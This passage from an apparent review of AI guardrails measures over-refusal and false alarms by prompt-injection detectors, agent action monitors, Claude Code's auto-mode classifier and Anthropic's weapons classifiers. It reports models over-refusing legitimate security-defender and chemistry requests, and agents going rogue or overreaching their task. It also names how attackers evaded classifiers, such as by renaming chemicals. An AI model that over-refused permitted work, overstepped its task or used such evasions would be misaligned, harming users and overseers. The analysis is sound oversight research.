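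Unit 42 doesn't give the number of prompts in each category. If each made up a quarter of the total, Platform 3 blocked 38% of the mathematics problems and 10% of the code reviews, and Platform 2 blocked 2.4% of the code reviews. A coding assistant on Platform 2 would then have about four times the platform's overall false-positive rate. Platforms 1 and 2 blocked only code reviews, so words like "kill" did not set off their filters.

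All three platforms blocked at least one code review. The published example is a harmless Python script that plots a model's representations of code edits in two dimensions. Unit 42 suggests that certain keywords or formats in code may resemble an exploit, but did not test this by removing keywords or reformatting the code. The team ran content filters and injection detection together, so the blocks could also come from an injection detector reacting to long or structured text. Injection detectors have done this in other tests, such as when *PIDS-Bench* wrapped harmless prompts in JSON.

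The output filters on Platforms 1 and 3 blocked no harmless answers. The results table lists two blocked answers for Platform 2, but a closer review found only one, and it contained harmful content. The team says the filters blocked so few answers because a model rarely produces disallowed content when the request is innocent.

### Security staff and the model's own refusals

Requests from security staff look more like attacks than those from most other groups. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examines 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The security team at Scale, the AI company that published the study, did the research. The study measures refusals by the main language model, not blocks by a separate guardrail classifier, so its figures are over-refusal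 rates rather than classifier false-positive rates.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright. The rate varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests with words such as "exploit", "payload", "shell" or "evasion" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as requests without them. Campbell interprets this as a reaction to vocabulary rather than intent. The zero refusal rate for log analysis, which rarely needs those words, is consistent with that interpretation. But the two groups contain different requests, and the words are probably more common in tasks such as malware analysis, which models might refuse however the request is phrased. Removing the words from the same requests,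 as Li and colleagues did for injection detectors, would distinguish between the two explanations.

When the team rewrote refused prompts to remove claims of authorisation such as "I'm on the blue team", the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the models treat a claim of permission as evidence that the request is dangerous. The starting rate is odd, because a sample of refused prompts should start at 100% unless a second run reversed most of the refusals. If answers vary that much between runs, part of the fall may be noise. Descriptions of an attack already under way made the models somewhat more likely to help, but that effect disappeared when the request also contained attack words or a claim of authorisation.

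These requests were legitimate because everyone who wrote them in the competition was a defender, but the text alone may not show that. The study shows that over-blocking affected defenders, most heavily in preventive work.

### Telling blocks and refusals apart

Zhang and colleagues separated a classifier's blocks from the model's own refusals by counting copies of the fixed sentence the classifier returns when it blocks. Anyone who runs the pipeline can do the same with stored responses, without sending new requests. The match has to be exact, because searching for similar wording or the same opening would count many of the model's refusals as classifier blocks.

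When a test doesn't separate the guard's blocks from the model's own refusals, the figure for the whole pipeline can only give bounds on how much the guard blocked. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, including a guard model with eight billion parameters. With that guard in place, 26 of the 100 harmless prompts went unanswered, compared with 8 for Vicuna alone. If Vicuna would refuse the same eight each time, the guard blocked between 18 and 26 prompts, depending on how many of those eight it also blocked, and removing it would let 18 more be answered. On 400 OR-Bench prompts the pipeline failed to answer 35%, which again combines the guard's blocks with Vicuna's refusals.

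Comparison with an undefended model can also show that a classifier adds few refusals. In *Beyond the Prompt*, LLaDA refused 12.22% of XSTest prompts on its own and 15.56% with ReFuse, the paper's combined detector. The detector therefore added about three points, and most of the refusals came from the model itself. Two defences that add protective text to the prompt raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 points. Both kept refusals below 1% on science, mathematics and programming tests, so those tests did not reveal the increase.

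Exact matching is misleading for defences like those two, which never block anything but make the model refuse more. Zhang and colleagues tested one such defence, SAGE, on five commercial models with 100 harmless prompts. The models refused between 3% and 20% of the prompts without SAGE and between 14% and 91% with it. Counting fixed sentences would attribute none of that increase to SAGE, so measuring it requires a comparison with the undefended model.

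Refusals are harder still to attribute when a model sits behind a company's interface, because the company may run its own filter. Some of these filters return an empty response, which Zhang and colleagues count as a refusal. That is reasonable for a user's purposes, but it combines refusals by the vendor's filter with refusals by the model. The same uncertainty would apply to the defenders' requests if the models behind them had vendor filters. An outsider can sometimes tell the two apart. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, did so with an F1 of 0.98, using response times, HTTP status codes and wording, after fitting their method to each target.

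WildGuard flags harmful prompts and can also classify a model's answer as a refusal. *Safety for Whom?* uses the refusal labels to count how often a chat model declines XSTest's safe prompts. The result is an over-refusal rate for the chat model, even though a guard model produced the labels. If WildGuard's output lacks the expected refusal label, the response counts as answered, so any such failures lower the reported rate.

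### Dialects, identity terms and languages

An average false-positive rate can hide groups of users whom a filter blocks much more often. Researchers documented this in classifiers for toxic comments well before guardrails for language models existed. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. To measure the effect, they filled sentence templates with different identity terms and compared the false-positive rate for each term t with the overall rate:

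false-positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A value of zero means every term has the same false-positive rate. Adding harmless text that contained the terms to the training data reduced the difference between their rates without lowering overall accuracy. Retraining an injection detector on harmless uses of "ignore" applies the same idea.

Classifiers can learn bias from their training labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on widely used sets of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators had made the same error when labelling the training data, so more data labelled the same way would not have fixed it. Annotators rated such tweets as offensive less often when the researchers told them the writer's dialect.

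Recent guard models cover languages better, but the published results seldom show which users get the false alarms. *PGuard* tested classifiers on user prompts in 17 languages (PolyGuardPrompts) and 12 languages (RTP-LX), and reports F1 for each set as a whole. WildGuardMix, an English set, is included here for comparison.

| Classifier | WildGuardMix (English) | PolyGuardPrompts | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|
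| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.887 | 0.865 | 0.877 |
| PolyGuard | 0.877 | 0.869 | 0.833 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| WildGuard | 0.869 | 0.726 | 0.589 |
| GradSafe | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.351 |

WildGuard and GradSafe do much worse outside English, although the test sets also differ in content. The F1 scores can't be used to tell whether speakers of other languages get more blocks or fewer. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a classifier that catches 42 of the harmful prompts and flags none of the harmless ones has an F1 of 0.59, the same as one that catches 72 harmful prompts and flags 72 harmless ones.

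To compare false-positive rates across languages, a tester could translate one set of harmless prompts into each language, have native speakers check the translations, and report a separate rate for each. For dialects and identity terms, the tester could vary the wording of a fixed set of sentences, as Dixon and colleagues did. The groups need to be large. For example, if a classifier flags 5% of prompts in one dialect and 10% in another, a test needs about 435 prompts in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

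## Experiments with agents that act in many steps

An agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, such as an email search or a banking service, and reading each result before choosing the next step. A false alarm usually does more damage to an agent's task than to a chat. If a filter blocks a customer's question about ibuprofen in a chat, the customer loses one answer and can rephrase. Liu describes an agent that has to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned "Password updated.", and the detector PIGuard gave that message a score of 1.00, the top of its scale. If the operator stops the agent there, the password has been changed but the bill hasn't been paid.

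Agents also face more checks. A detector may screen every tool result and a second classifier may screen every proposed action, so false alarms accumulate over a long task, as the earlier calculation for 50 checks showed. The harm from each false alarm depends on whether the operator stops the task, withholds the flagged text, attaches a warning to it or tells the agent to try another way.

Some studies run a classifier on stored tool results or actions and count its flags. Others let an agent attempt tasks with the classifier in place and count how many the agent finishes. The second method measures the full effect of false alarms, but its results also depend on how capable the agent is.

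### Tasks finished with a detector in place

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. For each task, a program checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the agent succeeded. An agent's benign utility is the share of tasks it solves when nobody is attacking it.

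With no defence, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 69% of tasks that contained no injections (its benign utility). Debenedetti and colleagues had a ProtectAI classifier scan every tool result and abort the agent if it flagged anything. They report that the classifier had too many false positives and "significantly degrades utility". Repeating the user's request after every tool call, a defence that blocks nothing, raised benign utility to 85.5%. When the tasks contained injections, the classifier cut the share that GPT-4o solved from 50% to 21%. That drop includes correct detections as well as false alarms, because the agent fails a task whenever the classifier aborts it.

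False alarms also make newer models fail many tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard cut the benign utility of DeepSeek-v4-Pro from 89.5% to 54.4%. Those percentages match 51 and 31 of the 57 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking settings. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against the model less than 10% of the time with no defence, and PIGuard reduced that to zero. If one task in 1,000 contained such an attack, PIGuard would prevent at most 0.1 successful attacks per 1,000 tasks and cause about 350 tasks to fail. Attacks written for the particular model would succeed more often, which would somewhat improve the ratio of attacks prevented to tasks failed.

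A better guard can avoid most of this loss. *CT0* (2026) tested guards that inspect both tool results and proposed changes on 32 AgentDojo tasks. The agent finished 23 of the harmless tasks with no guard, 13 with the smaller of two guard models and 22 with the larger. The larger guard also let through fewer attacks, 2 of 64, compared with 4 for the smaller one and 16 with no guard. A fixed set of regular expressions stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard. With 32 tasks, the ten-task loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one-task loss could easily be.

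Defences that look acceptable in AgentDojo can do worse on other benchmarks. *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more open-ended tasks, found that every defence it added to GPT-4o sharply lowered the share of tasks solved, and it says most of them showed strong over-defense. It measured these losses while the agents were under attack, so the losses also include tasks that a defence was right to stop.

### Flags on stored tool results

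Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls that comes with each AgentDojo task, with no agent and no attack, so every result the detectors checked was harmless. Liu did the same for τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors at their default thresholds. "Ordinary text" means passages from software documentation, business emails and web pages. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo injections each detector caught when Liu set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

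| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked | Injections caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
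| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 61.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% |

A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary text is a poor predictor of its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's results. Qualifire Sentinel flagged almost a fifth of ordinary text but hardly any tool results. The likely reason is that tool results are records, lists and short confirmations, while many detectors were trained on chat prompts and documents. Horizon-Labs, which did best on AgentDojo, was trained on text in the style of agent inputs.

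Liu calls false-positive behaviour on tool results a stable property of a detector, because detectors with high false-positive rates on AgentDojo tend to have high rates on τ-bench (a rank correlation of 0.67). The rates are much less stable than the rankings, with PIGuard's falling from 29.5% to 11.0% between the two benchmarks and Prismor's rising from 6.5% to 46.2%. A deployer can use these results to shortlist detectors but still needs to test them on its own tools.

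Raising the threshold would not fix the worst detectors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5% of the AgentDojo injections and PIGuard 2.1%. Prompt Guard 2 looks much better on AgentDojo than on the *PIDS-Bench* prompts, where it missed more than half the attacks. But on BIPIA's emails, tables and code, it caught only 10.4% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

The share of tasks blocked in the replay may overstate what a live agent would lose. PIGuard blocked 59.8% of tasks there, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro lost about 39% of the tasks it could otherwise finish. The two tests probably covered different settings, and a live agent may call other tools or manage without the blocked text.

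### Monitors for harmful actions

A monitor can also watch what the agent does. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on records of coding agent runs, which language models wrote following patterns from 127 security incidents. In some runs the agent goes rogue, meaning that it oversteps its task in a way that causes or risks harm, such as copying secrets to an outside server. The monitor reads one step at a time, and a single flag marks the whole run as rogue. The test measures only the classifier, because there was no live agent to stop.

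The main test used 108 rogue and 108 clean runs. Rogue runs make up 8.1% of the full collection of 7,935 test runs, and the last column of the table applies that base rate to the measured error rates.

| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision at 8.1% rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 7.8% |
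| Rules, with unclear steps sent to the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60.0% |
| o4-mini as judge | 88% | 0.9% | 89.6% |

An alert from the pattern rules raises the probability that a run is rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%. The 86.1% recall also overstates how well the rules work, because in rogue runs their first flag came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Many of those catches were false alarms on harmless steps.

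The GPT-4.1-mini judge's 60% precision is a rough estimate. It flagged six of the 108 clean runs, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 2.6% and 11.6%, which would give a precision of 42% to 77%. The figure for o4-mini depends on a single flagged run. Precision would also be lower in most deployments, because few would have a share of rogue runs as high as 8.1%. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, the GPT-4.1-mini judge's precision would be about 1.7%.

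A larger test in the same paper, with 639 rogue and 639 clean runs, reverses the ranking. The rules flagged 18.6% of the clean runs. The judge flagged 36.4% of them and caught only 62% of the rogue runs. At a base rate of 8.1%, the judge's precision would be about 13%, and the rules' could be as high as 32%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because its runs come from incident patterns that nobody used to develop the monitors. They say the larger set's clean runs were artificially easy for the rules and artificially hard for the judge. This explains the rules' result well, since the developers wrote them with the larger set's patterns at hand, but it is less convincing for the judge, a general-purpose model that never trained on those patterns. Until somebody tests the judge on real agent runs, the 5.6% from the smaller set is a weak basis for choosing it.

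Pattern rules can produce few false alarms. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested a list of 50 regular expressions on 630 single actions that a coding agent might propose, of which 188 were safe, 98 deserved a warning and 344 were dangerous. The list flagged none of the safe actions but missed 85.2% of the dangerous ones. This test also measures only the classifier.

| Check | Safe actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
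|---|---|---|
| 50 regular expressions | 0% | 85.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails input rail, custom prompt | 98.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a plain judge | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The 98.4% false-positive rate for NeMo Guardrails is weak evidence of how the library performs in normal use. Yang took its "self check input" rail, which normally screens user messages, and gave it a custom prompt asking whether an agent's action was safe. The model behind the rail was DeepSeek-V3, which flagged only 3.2% of the same safe actions when Yang asked it directly. The difference must come from the prompt or from how the rail handled the model's replies. Yang says it is "not a tuning artifact" and attributes it to the rail's design for chat, where a stray refusal does little harm. But the rail let through only three of 188 safe actions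 and no dangerous ones, so it could also be failing to read the replies and blocking by default. Running the rail with a different prompt and checking its logs would help show which explanation is right.

AgentTrust's results need caution as well. Yang wrote and labelled the scenarios and added rules when a scenario exposed a gap, so the 2.1% false-positive rate was not measured on unseen actions. Any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action counts as a false positive, even a warning that lets the action go ahead. The last row of the table shows the effect of using a judge that can only add flags. Misses fell from 22 of 344 to one, and flagged safe actions rose from four of 188 to nine. Yang found that the judge often flagged routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server, because it lacked information about the project's policies.

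### Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Its auto mode gives that decision to a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without a check. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

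The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model evaluates it again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
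|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If ten of the 10,000 calls had been dangerous, the second stage would have avoided about 810 false blocks but missed one more dangerous action. StepShield's combination of rules and judge did much worse on false alarms, partly because it accepted confident flags from the rules without review.

Both error rates are uncertain. The miss rate was measured on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The article also doesn't explain how Anthropic established that the 10,000 calls were benign. If Anthropic only assumed they were, 0.4% is a flag rate, and some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct.

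Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, more than half of sessions with 200 checked actions would end early if each false block stopped the session, assuming independent errors. Auto mode instead returns the denial to Claude with the reason and tells it to find a safer way. Anthropic says that a false positive therefore leads to a single retry, and that Claude usually finds another path. Retrying can't help when the blocked action is the only way to finish the task. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude stops and asks the user, or the program ends if no user is present. The detector that screens tool results in auto mode adds a warning and lets the text through, so its false alarms never withhold data from the agent. Anthropic gives error rates only for the action classifier and doesn't report how many tasks fail because of it.

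The alternative to a classifier is to ask a person for approval, and people approve nearly every request. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to that article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely than permission prompts.

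In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts rejected it only about 5% of the time. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. The study compares only how often dangerous commands were missed, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked that the testers would have approved.

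The August article gives no new false-positive rate, although Anthropic had since made the classifier stricter. After Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave it more context about the user's environment and reports that its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The extra context might have increased or reduced false blocks. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But this is a flag rate, so it doesn't show how many denials were mistaken.

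## Measurements on live traffic

Selected test prompts may look very different from what a service's users send. A provider can avoid that problem by running the classifier on real requests, either enforcing its decisions and counting the blocks or using a shadow deployment, which records the decisions without blocking anything. Both methods measure the flag rate rather than the false-positive rate. Two Anthropic papers describe such measurements in detail for classifiers meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

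### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They trained both on text that language models wrote to fit a "constitution", a plain-English list of forbidden and permitted subjects. In the chemical weapons version, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and spreading the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. The permitted list includes common medicines, school chemistry and cooking, as well as harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier should flag only chemical weapons. The output classifier scores the answer at every token and stops the stream as soon as one score passes the threshold.

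At Anthropic's invitation, an estimated 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that covered all four kinds of weapon. The prototype resisted the attacks well, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then lengthened the permitted list, trained on more data and reset the thresholds. The improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic with the prototype's constitution. With the narrower chemical weapons constitution, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

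The 0.38-point rise in the refusal rate comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by users on the Free and Pro plans. It is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers, so it excludes the model's own refusals. It amounts to about 19 conversations, and the true rise could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most test jailbreaks within three limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 points to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, and the refusal rate on single-turn WildChat prompts could not exceed 5%. This system blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, so the paper's best-known robustness result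 and its 0.38-point increase in refusals come from different systems.

### How the average hides chemists

The refusal rate of the chemical weapons classifiers depended heavily on who was asking.

| Requests | Refused because of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

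MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Only the first row describes live traffic. The WildChat conversations come from real users, but a language model picked out the ones about chemistry. The model was instructed to check whether someone wants chemistry information, including how to buy chemicals, but not whether the request is harmful, so a few of the 34 extra refusals could have been correct.

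A high refusal rate among a small group of users has little effect on the average. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled a GPQA chemistry question, the classifiers would refuse about a quarter of those conversations, which would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. At one in 100, the refusals would add 0.26 points, about two-thirds of the measured rise. Assuming independent errors, a chemist who asked ten such questions would have a 95% chance of at least one refusal, compared with about 4% for a user who had ten average conversations.

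GPQA probably overstates over-blocking for working chemists, who also ask for help with emails, spreadsheets and routine calculations. The 3.4-point figure from WildChat may understate it, since most people who ask a public chatbot about chemistry are not professionals. To measure it properly, Anthropic would need to report the over-blocking rate for accounts that regularly ask advanced chemistry questions.

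Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry. Harmless and dangerous synthesis questions can share most of their vocabulary, and a classifier needs to understand the reaction to tell them apart. To test this explanation, the researchers trained classifiers of different sizes and set each one's threshold to give the same robustness to jailbreaks, since a larger classifier might otherwise look better only because its threshold was more permissive. The larger classifiers generally flagged fewer MMLU and GPQA chemistry questions, which supports the explanation. However, the researchers fixed robustness at only 20%. A provider would need to catch far more attacks, and the benefit of size might be larger or smaller at the lower threshold this requires.

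Some over-blocking came from the policy and would remain even if the classifier applied it perfectly. The input classifier's instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, because attackers use codes to hide their requests. Under this policy, the classifier would be correct to flag a novelist who explains an invented language to Claude, and the novelist would get no answer.

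### Escalating instead of refusing

Attackers found ways around the separate input and output classifiers. One was to have the model call chemicals by innocent names such as "food flavorings", which an output classifier could miss because it read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then uses it as context to check the answer in batches of tokens. The exchange classifier takes about 50% more compute than the pair.

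The threshold was set so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This requires no labels, but it treats 0.1% as an acceptable refusal rate for a set that probably contains some harmful requests.

The next version was a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange, and a larger one, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads only what the small one flags. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one. Because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the team could set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal tests. The small classifier flagged about 10% of traffic. Refusing all of those exchanges would have made the product nearly as unusable as the 44% prototype for anyone who asked more than a few questions. The whole cascade refused 0.036% of production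 queries, so the second classifier cleared all but about one in 280 of the exchanges it received.

The saving follows from the same numbers. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, running the small one on every exchange uses 0.33 units and running the larger one on a tenth of them uses 0.1. The total is 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, as the paper reports.

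The second stage of a cascade can only clear flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first stage missed, and it may clear some that the first stage caught, as happened in Claude Code's auto mode. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the cascade's misses by stage. They rely on people paid to attack each system, and count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracts sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The final system in the table uses a probe as its first stage.

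| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Cost relative to the original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% |

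The vulnerability counts are too low to rank the last three systems by robustness. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two vulnerabilities, and the final system had one. The final system refuses more often than the cascade. Its clearest improvement is in compute, which fell by a factor of eight.

The first two systems both had thresholds set at 0.1% on WildChat, yet one refused almost twice as many production queries as the other. They guarded different Claude models, probably with different users, so the classifiers may not explain all of the gap. All four systems refused a smaller share of production queries than the 0.1% on WildChat. In contrast, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on Dolly's curated instructions and saw false alarms multiply on prompts from real users. Real conversations seem to be a safer stand-in for traffic than curated instructions,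 although these are only two examples.

### False alarms from the probe

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The probe scores every token during generation, and a single high score could interrupt a harmless answer. Long answers contain more tokens and so offer more chances for this to happen. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the problem during training by averaging the raw scores z over the latest 16 tokens:

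smoothed score at token t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose one token in a harmless answer scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. The smoothed score is about −1.4, which is below a threshold of zero. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

Training labels caused another kind of false alarm. Each label applies to a whole exchange, so two exchanges can open with the same harmless paragraphs but have opposite labels because one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm on the shared opening, which is far too high. To avoid this, the training loss weighted each position by the exponential of its smoothed score, so that a position scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The probe can then score the harmless opening as harmless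 with almost no penalty. A high estimate of harm anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalised severely, which is appropriate because one flag can end the answer.

With both thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat traffic, the probe stopped nearly as many recorded jailbreaks as the Haiku 4.5 classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. A provider that compared the two only on WildChat would not notice the extra flags on scientific requests.

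The final system sends an exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier when the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the external classifier helps because they make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers. But the formula gives slightly more than half the weight to the probe, which tends to give scientific requests high scores. If the blocking threshold were zero and the probe scored a chemist's question at 2, the external classifier would have to score it below −2.4 for it to get through. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate rate for scientific requests to the final system, so it isn't clear how often the external classifier scores them low enough to offset the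 probe.

Given the earlier results on size, a larger second-stage classifier might help scientists, and the cascade makes one practical because the second stage checks only 5.5% of traffic. A classifier that needs ten times as much compute as the current one would use about as much on that share as the current one would on 55% of traffic. That is still less than checking everything with the Haiku-sized model.

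### What a flag rate of 0.05% proves

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in every million. Anthropic's summary of the research calls this "a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries". The paper describes no step that separated harmless queries from harmful ones, so 0.05% is a flag rate on all traffic. With π again standing for the share of queries that are real attempts to get weapons information,

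flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Treating the 0.05% flag rate as the false-positive rate is a harmless mistake when measuring over-blocking. Attacks can only add to the flags, so when they are rare the false-positive rate can't be noticeably higher than 0.05%. If 0.02% of queries were real attacks and the system caught 90% of them, correct flags would account for 0.018 of the 0.05 percentage points, and the false-positive rate would be about 0.032%. If every flag were correct, it would be zero. The flag rate doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed.

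Anthropic could replace the ceiling with an estimate by reviewing a sample of the flagged queries. If reviewers judged 200 of every 500 flags per million queries to be mistaken, the false-positive rate would be about 0.02%, since nearly all the unflagged queries would be harmless. This is far easier than estimating missed attacks because reviewers would need to read only the flagged queries. People would still have to read users' conversations, which raises privacy problems, and chemists would have to judge the difficult cases.

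The rate for a small group can also be much higher than a low average. If advanced chemistry and biology made up 0.5% of queries, the system could flag 5% of them and 0.025% of everything else and still average 0.05%. For a group that sends 0.1% of queries, the average alone can't rule out a rate as high as 50%. The real rates are probably much lower, but the probe's higher flag rate on science and the earlier 26.05% on GPQA are good reasons to ask for a separate figure.

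Anthropic also describes the new 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The two figures are hard to compare because the 2025 figure is a rise in refusals per conversation and the newer one is a share of queries, and a conversation with several queries has several chances of a refusal. The older thresholds were also looser. They allowed half a percentage point on multi-turn WildChat conversations, five times the later setting of 0.1%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design with the 0.1% setting, it refused 0.073% of production queries, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. Much of the 87% drop therefore probably comes from stricter thresholds and a different unit of counting.

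The month in which some rates were measured is also unclear. The main text attributes the 0.05% to shadow deployment, when the system would not have refused anything, but an appendix describes the refusal rates of all four systems as coming from their first week after deployment. Users may behave differently once a classifier enforces its decisions. For example, they may reword a refused question and resend it, which could add flags.

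The 0.05% figure also covers only weapons that could cause mass casualties. Few people have ordinary reasons to ask about these, whereas programmers ask about software vulnerabilities every day, so the figure can't be applied to wider filters such as those on Claude Fable 5. Sharma and colleagues' results show how much scope matters. Classifiers built with the same methods refused 1.74% of traffic with the prototype's constitution and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate with the chemical weapons one.

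Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the test and published the result, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the traffic is private. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but peer reviewers don't normally see a company's logs. An independent evaluator with access to the classifier could at least measure how often it flags WildChat conversations and questions from working scientists. An auditor inside the company could review the flagged traffic.

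### Live figures for coding agents

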